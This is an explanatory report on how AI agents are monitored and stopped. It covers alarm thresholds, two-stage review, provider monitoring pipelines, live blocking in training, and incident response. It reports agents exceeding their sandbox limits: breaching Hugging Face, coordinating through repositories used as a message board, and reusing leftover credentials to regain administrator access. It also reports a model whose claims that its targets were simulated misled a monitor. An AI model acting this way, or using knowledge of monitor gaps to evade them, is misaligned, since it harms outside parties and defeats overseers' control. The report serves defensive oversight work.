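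Linking accounts through the people behind them has different drawbacks. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses, which are harder to change than a username. But a whole office may share an internet address, and colleagues may share a company card, so matching accounts may belong to different people. Identity checks can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their sessions. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents.

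No published figure shows how often providers wrongly link accounts. The closest figures cover all bans, whatever the reason. According to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 of them. These numbers can't give an error rate, because most banned users never appealed and a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

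Liao and colleagues warn that a monitor could combine unrelated harmless requests into what looks like a harmful plan. This mistake is especially hard to appeal because users can explain only their own sessions, and part of the evidence against them is in other people's sessions. A reviewer needs to see the whole group to find the mistake, but showing it to the user would expose the other users' work.

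## From alarm to response

A suspicion score changes nothing until software or a person acts on it. The mildest response is to log the score. A monitor can also pass the session to a slower reader, ask the user a question, refuse one step, pause the session or end it, and it can page a member of staff alongside any of these. A false alarm does much more harm with some responses than with others, so they need different thresholds.

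### A threshold for each response

Suppose a hostile step in the payment example would do $5,000 of damage and that any of the responses below would prevent it. The cost rule for setting thresholds then gives each response its own threshold. The costs are invented. The last column uses the probabilities from the hidden Markov example, which, if nobody intervened, were 0.5% at the login, 19% one step later and 94% two steps later.

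| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Threshold | First justified at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading by a model | $0.10 | 0.002% | Step 501 |
| Question to the engineer | $2 | 0.04% | Step 501 |
| Refusal of one step | $5 | 0.1% | Step 501 |
| Pause | $50 | 1% | Step 502 |
| End of the session | $2,000 | 29% | Step 503 |

The evidence at the login justifies asking the engineer or refusing the step, but not pausing the whole session. If the monitor could only end sessions, it would have to either wait until step 503 or act at 0.5%, ending 199 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

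The thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. When a pause prevents the damage, ending the session is worth $2,000 only if it prevents something more, such as another attempt as soon as somebody resumes the agent.

Asking a question causes little delay only when someone is there to answer it, and it helps only if that person is honest. An engineer whose agent has followed planted instructions will probably say that the second system isn't part of the task, but the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign would have approved the login. When the user is under suspicion, the question has to go to someone else, such as the owner of the system the agent is trying to enter.

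### What a second reader removes and loses

Anthropic's March figures for Claude Code's auto mode imply that the second stage upheld about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and nearly 90% of its correct ones, which gives a rough idea of what a second reader can do. The illustration below applies those rates to the earlier case of ten million sessions with 100 attacks, where the first reader flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. It assumes that a person spends half an hour on each remaining alarm. The last row uses a more sensitive first reader, which flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless sessions.

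| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that are real | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 50,000 |
| First and second readers | 81 | 5,000 | 1 in 63 | 2,500 |
| More sensitive first reader, then the second | 88 | 25,000 | 1 in 280 | 12,500 |

The second reader removes 95,000 false alarms from human review but also clears nine attacks. Lowering the first threshold catches seven more attacks but gives people 20,000 more false alarms to review. The last row probably overstates the number of attacks caught, because the attacks that only the more sensitive reader flags are the most like ordinary work, and the second reader would likely clear more than a tenth of them. The row may also overstate the number of false alarms, since mildly suspicious harmless sessions should be easier to clear.

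The nine lost attacks matter less if the software keeps the first alarm in the log after the second reader clears a session. If the alarm is discarded, the monitor can use only evidence from later steps to flag the session again. Keeping it lets the monitor combine the alarm with that evidence, and it may still catch the attack while the agent is running.

The second reader also needs evidence or abilities that the first lacks. Two models given the same misleading explanation may both treat it as true, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Claude Mythos 5's statements that its targets were simulated.

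Anthropic used a two-stage review on a much larger scale after it found the fourth of its 2026 incidents. It collected roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, evaluations, training environments and other sources. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

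The crude first stage cut the amount Claude had to read by a factor of about 50, which made the search practical. Finding the known incidents again is weak evidence of recall, though, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A filter for internet access could also discard an attack that stayed inside the company's network.

Anthropic's earlier search had gone wrong at the selection stage. Anthropic used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set that included the fourth incident. By the time that incident came to light, the activity had already ended, so Anthropic could notify the people affected but could not interrupt it.

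### OpenAI's half-hours

OpenAI rebuilt its internal monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads.

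OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want a run to continue. The staff who let the run continue after the port sweep alert of 27 June would have needed proof that the alarm was false, and none existed. But the rule covers only highest-priority alerts, so it would have helped only if the system had given that priority to a port sweep during a hacking test.

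The two half-hours add up to an hour, not counting the time before the classifiers flag anything. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly 300 an hour. A pause one hour after the first action would have prevented more than 98% of them. The payment agent, at an assumed 500 steps an hour, would finish its 100 attack steps in 12 minutes, possibly before staff received an alert. Paging staff can therefore limit a long attack, but stopping a short one requires a monitor that acts without waiting for them.

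People can respond this carefully only if alerts are rare. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's earlier monitor analysed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions produced a moderate alert that needed human review, and none produced an alert at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. The workload was manageable, but these figures are not evidence of good recall, because a monitor that missed most problems would also produce few alerts.

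### Blocking during training and evaluation

Anthropic's live classifier for internal cyber evaluations ends a task at the first flag, without waiting for anyone to review it. Anthropic has added a similar classifier to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, after pausing them for several weeks. Live blocking is harder to use there because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on practice tasks. If a block makes the model lose its score, training may favour attempts that the classifier misses instead of attempts that stay within the rules. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive, but doesn't explain how. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier.

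Before the summer, both companies had left much of their agents' work without live monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and training runs of its frontier models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that, by OpenAI's own account, its monitoring "wasn't running" during the Hugging Face breach, so the monitoring itself did not fail.

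OpenAI now requires its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by its Astra model. Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testing found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring as of July.

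Coverage for customers depends on whether the provider can tell that two requests belong to the same session. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can stop an agent automatically only if the customer's software preserves the conversation in a way that OpenAI can follow. Without that link, the system can send alerts but can't block the next request. The system doesn't cover any requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's programming interfaces. A customer who has set up alerts may wrongly assume that OpenAI will also stop the agent.

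### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge the alarm at step 501, a reviewer needs to see the login command and its result, the earlier step where the agent read the password, and the engineer's request. The reviewer also needs to know which systems the engineer was authorized to let the agent access.

Giving the reviewer all 501 steps would include this evidence but make it hard to find. A short case file with links to the full record would be better, because the reviewer could check whether the file left out evidence of an innocent explanation. The file should quote the original commands and results, since a summary by another model may repeat the agent's account of its actions.

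OpenAI's alerts to customers contain little detail. The first message contains only an identifier, which the customer's software can use to retrieve the category of concern and the number of the affected request. The category may be blank, for instance when the customer has chosen to have OpenAI retain no data. OpenAI tells customers to keep their own records of tool calls and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It also warns that a flag means the actions need review but does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

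That comparison is much easier when someone wrote down the scope before the session began. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and to give the same scope to a real-time monitor. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no internet access. A claim about the environment can be false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents, and then neither the agent nor the reviewer has a clear rule to apply.

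Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alarm. In Anthropic's checks on its training environments, human reviewers dismissed some true flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These flags concerned faulty tasks, which are far more common than attacks. Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a month-long freeze in the spring. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. For an agent session, a sensible criterion would require the reviewer to name the permission that covers the suspected step. "This is normal for a penetration test" would not be enough, since the target may belong to someone outside the contract.

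### When stopping does harm

Pausing is safest between the steps of a read-only investigation. If the payment agent has finished reading one log and not yet opened the next, the servers stay as they were while the engineer reads the alert. The main drawback is delay, which may be serious during an outage.

Other work is dangerous to leave half done. An agent that is converting a database may have changed some tables and not others, and the payment service may fail until somebody completes or reverses the conversion. An agent that has changed a server's password, but has not yet updated the programs that log in to it, will lock those programs out. Before stopping such a session, a responder needs to know what will happen if the agent doesn't finish. If the operation is permitted and the suspicion concerns something else, it may be safer to let the agent finish under supervision, with access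 only to the systems the operation needs. If the operation is the suspected attack, each further step adds damage and the responder should stop it at once. It is better still to check before a long operation begins, when a pause only delays the work.

A pause may also be impossible to reverse. OpenAI offers no general way to resume an API conversation that its misalignment monitoring has stopped. For those customers, a false alarm does as much harm as ending the session, so by the cost rule the threshold should be closer to the 29% in the invented example than to the 1%. The block also may not stop everything, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent. An action may finish before the alarm, and a command that the agent started earlier may keep running on the customer's machine. OpenAI advises customers to stop sending actions, not to retry automatically, and to review any changes the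 agent has already made.

After a real attack, ending one session may achieve little. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They blocked the evaluation from running anywhere and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all workloads of that model family were shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

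OpenAI had already paused an entire model in a less serious case. It suspended access to a long-running model that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use, then added evaluations, session-level monitoring and more controls for users before restoring limited access.

Responders also have to preserve evidence while they clean up. OpenAI's staff connected the attack on their own systems with the one on Hugging Face because of files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Deleting those files immediately would have removed the agents' tools but could also have hidden the second victim.

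Anything a stopped agent leaves behind can help the next one. OpenAI took the compromised package server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but on 19 July agents in a separate run found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In the payment example, cleaning up only what happened from step 501 onwards would leave a similar risk, because the agent read the password before the turn and the password remains in the session's record. The engineer has to change the password even though the agent was permitted to read the file.
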